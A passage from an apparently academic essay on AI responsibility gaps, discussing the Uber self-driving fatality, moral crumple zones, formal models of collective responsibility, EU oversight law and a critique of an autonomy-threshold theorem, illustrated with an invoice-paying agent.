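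The car's warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help, but Vasquez was supposed to be watching the road whether or not the car warned her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. Vasquez had been streaming a video throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. But her lawyers said she was looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone while the video played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

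By the NTSB's account, Vasquez met the control and epistemic conditions far better than the clerk who had 28.8 seconds per invoice. She could have stopped the car, and she knew her job was to watch the road. People are very poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail, so staying alert was difficult, but that doesn't excuse playing a video.

Uber was also at fault. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.

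Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez very differently. In March 2019, a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*). The attorney's office gave no further explanation (Jones Day, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

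There was no responsibility gap in this case, and it gives the closure premise some support, because having a person at the wheel did mean that someone in the car was responsible. But suppose Vasquez had been alert all evening and had glanced for three seconds at the tablet on which Uber asked its drivers to record unusual events. She might have missed Herzberg without being at fault. Anyone still responsible would have been at Uber, and would have been just as responsible if they had sent the car out empty.

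### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex system fails, people can blame the nearest human operator, even if she had little control over what happened. This protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had ignored persistent trouble with the plant's filters, and designers had left the operators without the information they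 needed.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. She describes certification rules under which an autopilot has worked correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is by definition the only part of the system that can have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. Elish notes that the public learned of the Therac-25 radiation machine's overdoses only after months of inquiries had established that the manufacturer was at fault. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicized accidents, when people look for an explanation before anyone has investigated.

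The Uber crash only partly fits Elish's idea. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against Vasquez, the driver, were possible, which is the pattern Elish describes. But Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were acting on false information. I think that she deserved much of the blame she got, and that the greater injustice was that people at Uber got so little.

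A moral crumple zone can make the closure premise look true when it is false. After every accident, people can find a name on the approval form, and they may stop looking for anyone else. Green finds the same pattern in government. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, both the companies behind the system and the chief of the department that adopted it blamed the officers who had used it.

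### How people divide the blame

Experiments give some support to the idea that adding a person draws blame away from the machine. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which people considered imaginary crashes where a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

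When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, participants blamed a machine main driver less if the second driver was human. In the first study, the machine's blame score was 57.2 with a human second driver and 68 with a machine second driver. In the second study, it was 59.5 when a human was supposed to be supervising and 75.6 when the machine drove alone.

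Part of this drop may be reasonable. A machine that fills both roles has made both mistakes, so it might deserve more blame than a machine that made only one. But participants also blamed the human more than the machine when both had failed. The difference was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, but much smaller in some of the later ones, and only 2.6 points in the largest, which had 2,000 participants. The bias therefore seems real but may be slight.

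In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people in their studies blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether it was a human or a machine. The more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

As Kiener argues, two people can each be fully answerable for the same harm. But if people treat blame as a fixed amount to share out, an overseer who looks careless makes the company look better, even if they have no bias against humans. A firm that cared only about its reputation would then have a reason to employ such an overseer even if she never caught an error.

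### Would closer involvement help?

If approval falls short because the person comes in too late and knows too little, the firm could involve her earlier and more often. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, but they argue that it has a drawback.

They model the machine as a program that can pause, put a question to a person and continue with her answer. A question is "real" if different answers could lead to different sets of possible results. The power to stop the machine does not count. They distinguish three arrangements by the number of real questions:

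- In **trivial monitoring** there are none. The person can only let the machine carry on or stop it.
- In an **endpoint action** there is exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the result.
- In an **involved interaction** there is more than one, with no fixed limit, and the machine works on each answer before asking the next question.

A route planner, for example, could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several routes to choose from, or ask when she wants to leave, which roads she dislikes and how often she wants to stop. Answering questions can be much easier than choosing from a list. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers, too many for anyone to read as a list.

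Chiodo and colleagues claim that these arrangements involve an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and identifying who is responsible for it. In an involved interaction, the questions and answers show how the machine reached its result, so the decision is easier to explain. But the person's and machine's contributions become so entangled that it is harder to say whose decision caused a failure. With trivial monitoring or an endpoint action, the machine's reasoning stays hidden, but the person's part in the result is clear.

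I doubt the trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose the invoice agent asks the clerk whether the supplier is familiar, whether the amount is what she expected, and whether she has phoned to confirm the new bank account. She answers yes to all three, although she never made the call. The record of their exchange explains the payment and shows that she was at fault, so more involvement has made responsibility easier to assign here.

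The claim is more plausible for long exchanges in which each question depends on earlier answers. Even then, the firm could rerun the agent with a different answer and see whether it still pays. If the agent behaves differently from run to run, the firm could repeat the test. If the agent paid the forgery in 90 runs out of 100 with the clerk's answer and in 20 out of 100 with the correct one, that would be good evidence that her answer mattered. Such tests won't always be possible, and several small mistakes may do harm only in combination. But if the people involved were at fault, difficulty in working out who contributed what doesn't create a responsibility gap.

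At the other end of the scale, trivial monitoring identifies who clicked "approve" but doesn't show that this person deserves blame. Chiodo and colleagues recognize this danger, classing Uber's arrangement as trivial monitoring and describing Vasquez as a scapegoat. But they wrongly suggest that civil liability also fell on her, since Uber settled with the family.

The type of arrangement also does not determine whether the overseer meets the conditions for responsibility. A clerk who can only approve or reject payments is a trivial monitor, but rejecting a forged invoice is enough to save the $40,000. If she had ten minutes and a telephone to check the invoice, she could be fully responsible for approving it. A clerk who had to answer 20 questions about every invoice would be in an involved interaction, but 1.44 seconds for each answer would be too little time to check anything.

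### Meaningful human control

Supporters of human oversight can accept all this and say that the rule should require real control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it has wide support, but Green notes that there is no consensus on what it means.

The best-known philosophical account, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons that matter to the people it serves. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and appreciate that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

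Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual actions. An invoice agent could satisfy both while running unsupervised, if it reliably stopped at signs of fraud and the manager understood its limits and accepted that she would have to answer for it. The clerk with 28.8 seconds per payment might satisfy neither. If this account of control is right, approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control, so the account does not support the gap argument's usual remedy. It also does not settle who was to blame for paying the original forged invoice. The agent failed to respond to a mismatch that mattered, and although a manager had accepted responsibility for the agent in general, it doesn't follow that she was to blame for that payment.

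Approval does work in some settings. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that act alone when only one answer is likely to be right and otherwise give a person a short list of candidates. On certain tasks, choosing from the list makes people more accurate. They also suggest having overseers form their own view of a case before they see the machine's output. Htin proposes having judges write down their reasoning before seeing a risk score and training overseers on examples of the machine's failures. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers are more likely to have the right intentions if the job is motivating and satisfying.

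The firm could use a simple program, separate from the agent, to compare bank details and send the clerk every invoice with a mismatch or a new supplier. If that came to 50 a day, she would have 9.6 minutes for each, which is enough to telephone the supplier. The firm could also plant a few test forgeries every week to keep her in practice and measure how many she catches. If she then carelessly approved a real forgery, it would be fair to blame her.

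But the other 950 payments would go through without approval, and they would eventually include a forgery. Selective approval therefore satisfies only a weaker closure premise, that a responsible person will be available more often. A sensible defender of limits may want no more than that, but she then has to show that the additional cases with a responsible person outweigh the drawbacks of the limits. Much of the benefit in this example comes from a program that compares two numbers, which would catch the mismatch whether or not anyone was responsible.

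### What European law requires

Two European laws make human oversight a legal duty. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing them a loan. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then she can usually ask for a human to intervene.

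Green objects that a company might escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. European regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a bank can't always avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to a human.

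Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

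Article 14 comes close to requiring the first two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, and its warning about automation bias touches on the third. Htin criticizes such laws for requiring oversight without ensuring that people are capable of it, and argues that requiring a task no human can reliably perform in effect requires people to fail.

Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. By that standard, an overseer who stops one fatal overdose in three is worth having, even if nobody could fairly blame her for missing the other two. Neither law would normally apply to the invoice agent, which pays companies and makes no significant decisions about individuals, so the firm may decide for itself whether employing a clerk is worth the cost.

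## Is there a level of autonomy below which someone is always responsible?

The closure premise is that if AI autonomy stays below some level, someone is responsible for every harm. This can be true only if lowering autonomy removes every cause of responsibility gaps. Some gaps have causes other than autonomy and would remain even if a firm replaced all its AI agents with people.

### Other causes of gaps

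One cause is that too many people contribute. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, arguing that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the idea to machine learning, along with three other obstacles to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996: the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and companies' ownership of software without liability for it. All four obstacles can arise even when the machine does not act on its own.

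Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the culpability gap predates AI, which has only created new versions of it that make it more visible. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further and argues that the responsibility gap for AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. If so, limiting a machine's autonomy would not affect the underlying problem.

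Opacity is another cause, and it comes in several forms. A neural network may be so complicated that nobody can explain its output, even if it only recommends payments for a person to make. A company may also keep its methods secret. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) adds "unwitting opacity", which occurs when the people who build or use a system don't think to record how they did it. If nobody at a firm wrote down who had exempted repeat suppliers from checks, that person is still responsible for the exemption, even though the firm can't identify her. Of these forms, only the unexplained network might leave nobody responsible, because people may have been unable to foresee what it would do.

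Gaps can also arise when simple systems interact. Suppose the firm has two programs from different vendors, and neither program learns. One pays any invoice under $200 without checks. The other marks a supplier as trusted once the firm has paid it. A forger sends an invoice for $150, waits a week, and then sends one for $40,000, which is paid because the forger is now a trusted supplier. Both programs followed their rules, and each rule is sensible by itself. Whoever connected them may have been careless, but in a firm with hundreds of such programs, it might be unreasonable to expect anyone to have noticed this combination.

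Finally, an organization may fail to assign a task to anyone. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use the example of a paper that nobody reviews for a conference. If the organizers assigned the paper to a reviewer, she is responsible for the missing review, but if they assigned it to no one, no reviewer can be responsible, however simple the software that manages the submissions.

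### Groups without machines

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, study how a group's rules affect who is responsible for what the group does. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if she can plan and tell right from wrong, her conduct helped cause the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to help cause it. She can be responsible even if she could not have prevented the outcome by herself.

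Even on this fairly generous account, a group of people can cause an outcome that none of them is responsible for. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each has to guess between Grand Central Station and Café Central, which are equally likely, and they guess differently. Neither could have made a choice with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void.

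Failures of coordination can be serious, even if a missed meeting looks like an accident. Braham and van Hees cite the economist Samuel Bowles, who describes a similar coordination problem among Indian sharecroppers and considers it one source of their poverty.

Voting can also seem to leave no one responsible. Da Silva recounts a case of Pettit's in which three employees must decide whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. The cut goes ahead only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Each employee says no to a different question, so every question passes by two votes to one, and the firm cuts pay even though all three opposed it. Pettit thinks no individual is responsible. Braham and van Hees disagree, because any of the three could have blocked the cut by voting no on a question where she honestly thought the answer was yes. Whether this case contains a gap therefore depends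 on whether it is reasonable to expect people to vote insincerely.

Braham and van Hees describe a second problem, fragmentation, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. A hiring committee has to choose among two social choice theorists, Alice and Ben, and an econometrician, Charlie. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair breaks it in favor of Ben. The member who voted for Alice could have voted for Charlie, so she shares responsibility for the hiring of a theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie shares responsibility for the hiring of a man, but not for the hiring of a theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

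Their theorem connects the two problems. Suppose a procedure has at least three possible outcomes, every feature of its outcome always has someone responsible for it, and everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for the same features. Then the procedure has a dictator, a single person who can force any outcome.

A group without a dictator can still avoid responsibility voids by accepting fragmentation. Braham and van Hees recommend doing so, because voids would let culpable managers escape blame. But a firm in which several people share decisions cannot expect to find, after every harm, that the same people are responsible for all of it. Reducing the autonomy of the firm's software would not change that.

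### What a final say achieves

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, reach a related result with a stricter definition of responsibility. They count a person as responsible for an outcome only if she could at some point have prevented it, whatever anyone else did. One example is a senate with two members and a vice president who votes only to break ties. If both senators vote yes, neither is responsible for the result, because if one had voted no, the vice president could still have broken the tie with a yes. The vice president is not responsible either, because she never got to vote.

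Naumov and Tao prove that, when the decision is yes or no and everyone knows what the others have already done, a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, however the process unfolds, at some point one person can settle the matter either way, though it need not be the same person each time. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) shows that any procedure that never makes several people responsible for the same outcome must also be an elected dictatorship.

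An approval rule seems to give someone the final say, since a clerk can approve or reject each payment. But Naumov and Tao conclude that to be responsible, a person must also have known which action would prevent the outcome. Suppose Alice holds a long straw and a short straw with the ends hidden, and Bob draws the short one. He could have drawn the long one, but he had no way to know which it was, so it would be strange to blame him. Similarly, the clerk with 28.8 seconds per invoice could have rejected the forged one, but she couldn't tell which it was.

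The model also suggests that a firm can give someone the final say without restraining the agent. Naumov and Tao imagine a dean who may decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three. Whatever the committee decides, the dean is responsible, because she could have settled the question herself. She would also be responsible if she passed it to an AI agent, however autonomous.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

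A rule may leave a responsibility gap for one kind of mistake but not another. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov discuss American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. Suppose the board, which votes first, votes no, and the state executes a prisoner who later turns out to have been innocent. By the strict definition, the board is not responsible, because the governor might have refused clemency anyway. The governor is not responsible either, because she could not overrule the board.

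If both the board and the governor wrongly spare a dangerous prisoner, however, both are responsible, since either could have stopped it. Similarly, if a firm requires two managers to sign large payments and both approve a forged request, each could have refused. But if they both refuse to pay an honest supplier, who then goes bankrupt, neither could have made the payment alone. Adding approvers therefore makes it easier to find someone responsible for a bad payment but harder to find someone responsible for a bad refusal.

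Jiang and Naumov's idea of higher-order responsibility is one way to deal with such gaps. A person is second-order responsible for a harm if no one is responsible for it in the ordinary way and she could have prevented this gap. The clemency board meets this condition because, if it had voted yes, the governor would have had the final say and would have been responsible for any execution that followed. Likewise, when no one is assigned to review a paper, the conference chair is second-order responsible for the missing review. If the chair falls ill and the organizers appoint no replacement, there is a second-order gap, for which a third person may be responsible.

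Jiang and Naumov prove that someone is responsible for a harm at order *n* or lower when *n* agents each act once in a fixed order, each knows what the earlier ones did, and some combination of actions would have avoided the harm. This is the closest thing in these models to a guarantee that someone is always responsible, and it holds at every level of autonomy.

But responsibility of this kind can be very different from blame. In one of their examples, factories A, B and C each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg in the river would kill the fish. They decide in that order whether to dump it. If A dumps its pollutant, the fish die, but A is not responsible in the ordinary way, because B or C might have killed them anyway. A is only third-order responsible. Most people would say that A is to blame for poisoning the river. Some of the gaps in these models exist only because the definition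 holds people responsible only if they could have guaranteed a better result. A would not have that excuse under Braham and van Hees's weaker condition.

In the invoice case, the manager could have appointed a clerk with the time and authority to check payments, and the clerk would then have been responsible for a careless approval. The manager may therefore be second-order responsible for the loss. But if she had good reason not to appoint anyone, this means only that she should explain her decision. The theorem also treats people and machines alike, so the agent it identifies might be software. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility should then probably pass to the owner or manufacturer, but this does not follow from the theorem.

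### Which limits affect which causes

The table lists four common safeguards alongside the causes of responsibility gaps. Logging does not limit autonomy, since a system can act just as freely while recording what it does.

| Cause of the gap | Human approval | Narrower permissions | No learning in use | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many contributors | Adds another contributor | Little effect | No effect | Show who did what |
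| A model no one can explain | Helps if the approver can check the result independently | Reduce the damage | Keeps the model fixed, but no clearer | Record its actions, but not always its reasons |
| Interacting systems | Helps if the approver can see all of them | Can separate the systems | Stops them adapting to each other | Help people reconstruct events |
| No one appointed | Fills the post, if the approver has time and information | No effect | No effect | May reveal that the post is empty |

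No limit on autonomy deals with all four causes, and approval makes one of them worse. Narrower permissions are often the most effective way to reduce harm, but they do the least to ensure that someone is responsible. If the firm caps its agent's payments at $500, it loses less to each forgery, but still no person made the error. A forger could send 80 invoices for $500 each, and the firm would lose the whole $40,000 with no one to blame for any of the payments.

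Defenders of the closure premise could reply that these other gaps are ordinary and tolerable, and that a limit on autonomy only has to prevent the new ones that machines create. This premise is more modest, but its defenders still need a reason to think that machines create no gaps below some level of autonomy.

### Tibebu and Shemtaga's threshold

Tibebu and Shemtaga offer the most direct argument for such a level. Their theorem is about feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. For example, an invoice agent might send payments to a clerk, learn from her corrections, and use what it has learned to decide what to send her next. They ask how to divide responsibility for an outcome that only the members of the loop can affect, and they require the division to satisfy four axioms:

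- **Attributability:** a member can have a share of the responsibility only if its actions made a difference to how likely the outcome was.
- **Foreseeability bound:** a member's share can't be larger than the probability it could have given the outcome, based on what it did and what it knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to matter.
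- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem uses two of Tibebu and Shemtaga's four measures of autonomy. Executive autonomy is how often an agent acts in ways its supervisor probably wouldn't, and epistemic autonomy is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Multiplying them gives the agent's "compound autonomy". Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that an agent partly follows human wishes and partly follows its own policy. Under this assumption, compound autonomy is the part of the agent's behavior that comes from both its own policy and information that others lack.

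Suppose the invoice agent has an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8, which gives it a compound autonomy of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no one in the loop can then foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. This includes the agent, because the outcome depends on how the clerk responds to it. The foreseeability bound therefore limits the clerk and the agent to a share of at most 0.28 each, or 0.56 in total. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, so at least 0.44 of the responsibility is left unassigned.

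If a loop has *n* members and its least autonomous AI agent has a compound autonomy of *c*, the shares can total at most *n*(1 − *c*), which is less than 1 whenever *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for a loop of three, and 0.9 for a loop of ten. If a system contains several loops, the smallest one that includes both people and machines sets the threshold.

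Tibebu and Shemtaga draw a trilemma from this. No system of this kind can combine autonomy above the threshold, shares that stay within what each member caused and could foresee, and a full division of responsibility in which someone has a substantial share. The firm can leave the 0.44 unassigned. It can assign it to someone who did not cause or foresee that much of the harm, which risks creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Or it can reduce the agent's autonomy, as the gap argument recommends.

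The third option may still leave a gap, because the theorem lets AI agents have shares of responsibility too. Suppose the firm lowers the agent's compound autonomy to 0.4, which is below the threshold for a loop of two. The clerk's share can now be at most 0.6, so the software must be responsible for at least 0.4 of the harm. If software can't be responsible for anything, no one is responsible for that part. The clerk could bear all of the responsibility only if the agent's compound autonomy were zero. With two clerks and one agent in a loop, the people could bear all of it only if the agent's compound autonomy were 0.5 or less, although the theorem's threshold is 0.67.

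### Can people foresee what an autonomous agent will do?

People can often foresee what will happen even if they share little of an agent's information, but the theorem depends on the claim that they can't. An agent that pays an average of one forged invoice per 100,000 and handles 250,000 invoices a year has about a 92% chance of paying at least one forgery in a year. Its manager can know this from its record without knowing anything about how it thinks. Yet if the agent's compound autonomy is 0.72, the theorem puts the manager's foresight at 0.28 or less.

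The manager may already have a high estimate of the chance of harm before she knows what is going on inside the agent, though knowing would help her improve it. The limit on foresight in Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix allows for this, because it starts with how common the outcome is and adds an amount for what the person knows about the agent. Their main theorem leaves out how common the outcome is, so it confuses foreseeing a harm with understanding the agent. A harm that happens nine times out of ten would then count as unforeseeable just because the machine that causes it is hard to understand.

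Rare harms create the opposite problem. The agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of paying a forgery on any given occasion. If the clerk and the agent each have only that much foresight, their shares can total at most 1 in 50,000, so nearly all the responsibility is unassigned. This would be true even if the agent had no autonomy and did only what the clerk would have done. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a full division exists below the threshold assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which it doesn't for rare events.

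So the same agent can pass or fail depending on whether the outcome is defined as "a forged invoice this year" or "this forged invoice". Philosophers already disagree about which of these a person must foresee to be responsible, and the mathematics does not resolve the disagreement.

It is also doubtful that foresight should limit responsibility in this way. Suppose a woman loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, and fires at a stranger. She gives his death a probability of one in six, so the foreseeability bound caps her share of the responsibility at about 0.17. Yet if he dies, she is fully to blame, because imposing a one in six risk of death on him was outrageous.

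### Why should responsibility come in shares?

Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. Kiener rejects this because two people can each be fully answerable for the same death. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the axiom partly by citing joint and several liability, under which a court may hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But this doctrine counts against the axiom, because if two defendants are each liable for the whole harm, their shares add up to 2 rather than 1.

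Treating responsibility as shares also has an odd consequence when a loop gets bigger. The clerk and the agent exceed their threshold with a compound autonomy of 0.72. If the clerk's corrections pass through two more employees before they reach the agent, the loop has four members and a threshold of 0.75. Each member may bear 0.28, so the total can reach 1.12 and the gap closes, even if the new employees understand the agent no better than the clerk. The theorem allows more autonomy because more people can share the blame, whereas the problem of many hands suggests that adding people makes responsibility harder to find.

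The non-vacuity axiom can block this maneuver only if the required minimum is high enough. In the larger loop, no one would qualify at a minimum of 0.3, but all four could at 0.2. Tibebu and Shemtaga do not specify the minimum's value.

They also consider requiring the shares to add up to less than 1. If half the responsibility is enough, the threshold for a loop of two rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the original clerk and agent pass. They say that how much to require is a moral question, not a mathematical one. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have helped cause the outcome. The number 0.44 therefore measures how far a system falls short of one ideal of individual responsibility.

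### What the threshold would rule out

Even someone who accepts the axioms would get a strange policy from them, because in this model human oversight can introduce the problem that an approval rule is supposed to solve. The theorem applies only to loops with feedback. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe elected officials who review everything that four AI systems produce, without the systems adapting to their responses while a decision is under way. They conclude that this arrangement passes at any level of autonomy. An invoice agent that pays every bill without approval and never learns from anyone's reaction would also pass. If the firm adds a clerk and lets the agent learn from her corrections, it creates a loop, and the system may now fail.

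The threshold is also unlikely to affect a useful invoice agent. An executive autonomy of 0.9 means that nine-tenths of the agent's actions are ones the clerk would not have been likely enough to take, and few firms would keep such an agent. An agent that departs from her judgment on only 1% of payments has an executive autonomy of 0.01, and its compound autonomy can't be higher than that. This is far below the threshold, but the agent could still pay the forged invoice with nobody at fault.

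Getting below the threshold also doesn't require restricting what the agent may do. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that transparency can't solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy, but also that it lowers epistemic autonomy. Suppose the agent shows the clerk more of the evidence behind its decisions, and its epistemic autonomy falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Its compound autonomy is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5, although it still pays every invoice without approval. If that were enough to close the gap, premise 4 of the gap argument would be doubtful, because sharing information usually has smaller drawbacks than forbidding the agent to act.

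There is little evidence on whether real systems fall above or below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through examples of a hospital with a compound autonomy of 0.175 and a trading firm at 0.621, both with a threshold of 0.67, but they chose these values themselves. The trading firm exceeds the threshold only after they raise its agents' autonomy to 0.7, which leaves 0.1 of the responsibility unassigned. They also generated 3,000 random systems and found a shortfall in every one above its threshold and in none below. But they calculated the shortfall with the theorem's own formula, so almost no other result was possible. They acknowledge that the experiments test the model's internal consistency and not whether it fits real systems.

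*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) proposes a boundary that is easier to observe, the point where AI agents produce decisions faster than people can check them. It argues that past this point, no one both authorizes a decision and understands it. Better models and more automated tests may move the boundary but can't remove it. An organization that reaches it has to slow the agents down, make someone responsible for the decisions as a whole, or let the system run and accept liability for it.

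If a proper check takes two minutes, the boundary for the invoice agent is 240 payments a day for each clerk. The firm could get below it by slowing the agent down, or by hiring four more clerks and still paying 1,000 invoices a day. Either change would give the clerks time to judge each invoice themselves, without reducing the agent's ability to assess invoices on its own.

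## Can people take on moral responsibility for machines they do not control?

According to premise 4 of the gap argument, no measure with fewer drawbacks than limiting autonomy would ensure that someone is responsible. The firm could test this by finding someone to accept responsibility for its invoice agent without reducing the agent's autonomy. Several philosophers think people can take on responsibility in this way, by agreement or because of their role, but they disagree about what kind of responsibility it would be.

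Suppose the forged invoice copied a small supplier's real, unpaid invoice for $40,000. The agent paid the forger, marked the debt as settled and rejected the supplier's own invoice as a duplicate. Two months later, the supplier has run short of cash and laid off an employee. The firm still owes the money, but the supplier also wants to know what happened. Who could explain it to them, and what could that person honestly say?

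### Agreeing in advance to take the blame

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for whatever happens in a war, and that neither the programmers nor an unfeeling machine is a suitable candidate. But they think he overlooked that someone could volunteer. A president or general could sign a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, however unpredictable. Signing would be a condition of holding the office. The signer would have the office's prestige as a reward, and would also get the credit for anything admirable the weapons did.

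Sparrow thought it unjust for an army to declare an officer responsible. Champagne and Tonkens reply that it isn't unjust if the officer consents. They admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, because the agreement may be the officer's only connection to the harm, but they answer that a scapegoat doesn't choose the role. If someone forces her to sign, whoever forced her is to blame instead. If nobody will sign, the army shouldn't use the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since the answers might be enough to halt development.

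They compare the officer to a patient who consents to treatment and to a ship's captain who accepts blame for her crew. Neither comparison shows that the officer can take on blame. A patient who consents to an operation gives up her right to complain about a known complication, but nobody thinks she is to blame for it. As for the captain, Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, explains that international law punishes commanders for their own failure to prevent or punish crimes, not simply because their subordinates committed them. A captain might also resign over a mistake that wasn't hers, but resigning doesn't make her guilty of it.

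Kiener argues that signing makes no difference to whether the officer is to blame. On all the main theories of blame, blaming someone implies that they were at fault. If the officer did nothing wrong, blame doesn't fit her, and she can't make it fit by accepting it, just as people can't make themselves deserve hatred by saying they do. If she did something wrong, she is to blame whether or not she signed. The same goes for punishment, because a criminal sentence expresses blame.

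Signing for a machine may also give a person a new duty. A manager who signs for the invoice agent takes on the job of watching it. If she then ignores reports of suspicious payments, she is at fault for neglecting a duty she would not otherwise have had. But if she does the job well, she still isn't to blame for the forged invoice.

Champagne and Tonkens could point out that criminal law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault. Kiener replies that it normally does so for minor offenses that carry little stigma, whereas shooting prisoners is a war crime. Having a choice makes the burden fairer, but the officer chooses only once, before she knows what the weapons will do. Letting her decide again before each mission would be fairer still, but she might then refuse, and the responsibility gap would stay open.

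In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) also call the blank check a form of scapegoating, and they point out that the owner of a self-driving car holds no high office. They also don't think that knowingly taking a risk makes someone responsible for the result. A tourist knows she might get mugged, but she isn't responsible if she is. This example is weaker than it seems because the tourist risks her own safety, while the officer puts other people in danger.

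Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose that only those who can respect other people's rights, and can be blamed for violating them, are entitled to act freely. A machine doesn't meet these conditions, so its user lends it her freedom to act and is responsible for what the machine does with that freedom. This is a good reason why users can't disown their machines' actions. But Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke use "responsible" to mean deserving blame or punishment, so they would still need to explain what a careful user did wrong.

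Having people accept blame for machines could also lead to more harm. Suppose again that human operators cause 100 harms a year and are to blame for them, while a machine would cause 60. An officer who signs for the machine takes the blame for 60 harms, but if she keeps the operators, she may be to blame for none. She therefore has a strong incentive to refuse, which would result in 40 extra harms a year, as many as a limit on autonomy would. Filler warns that when AI could reduce civilian harm, a commander who prefers a slower or less discriminating human process may have dirty hands too.

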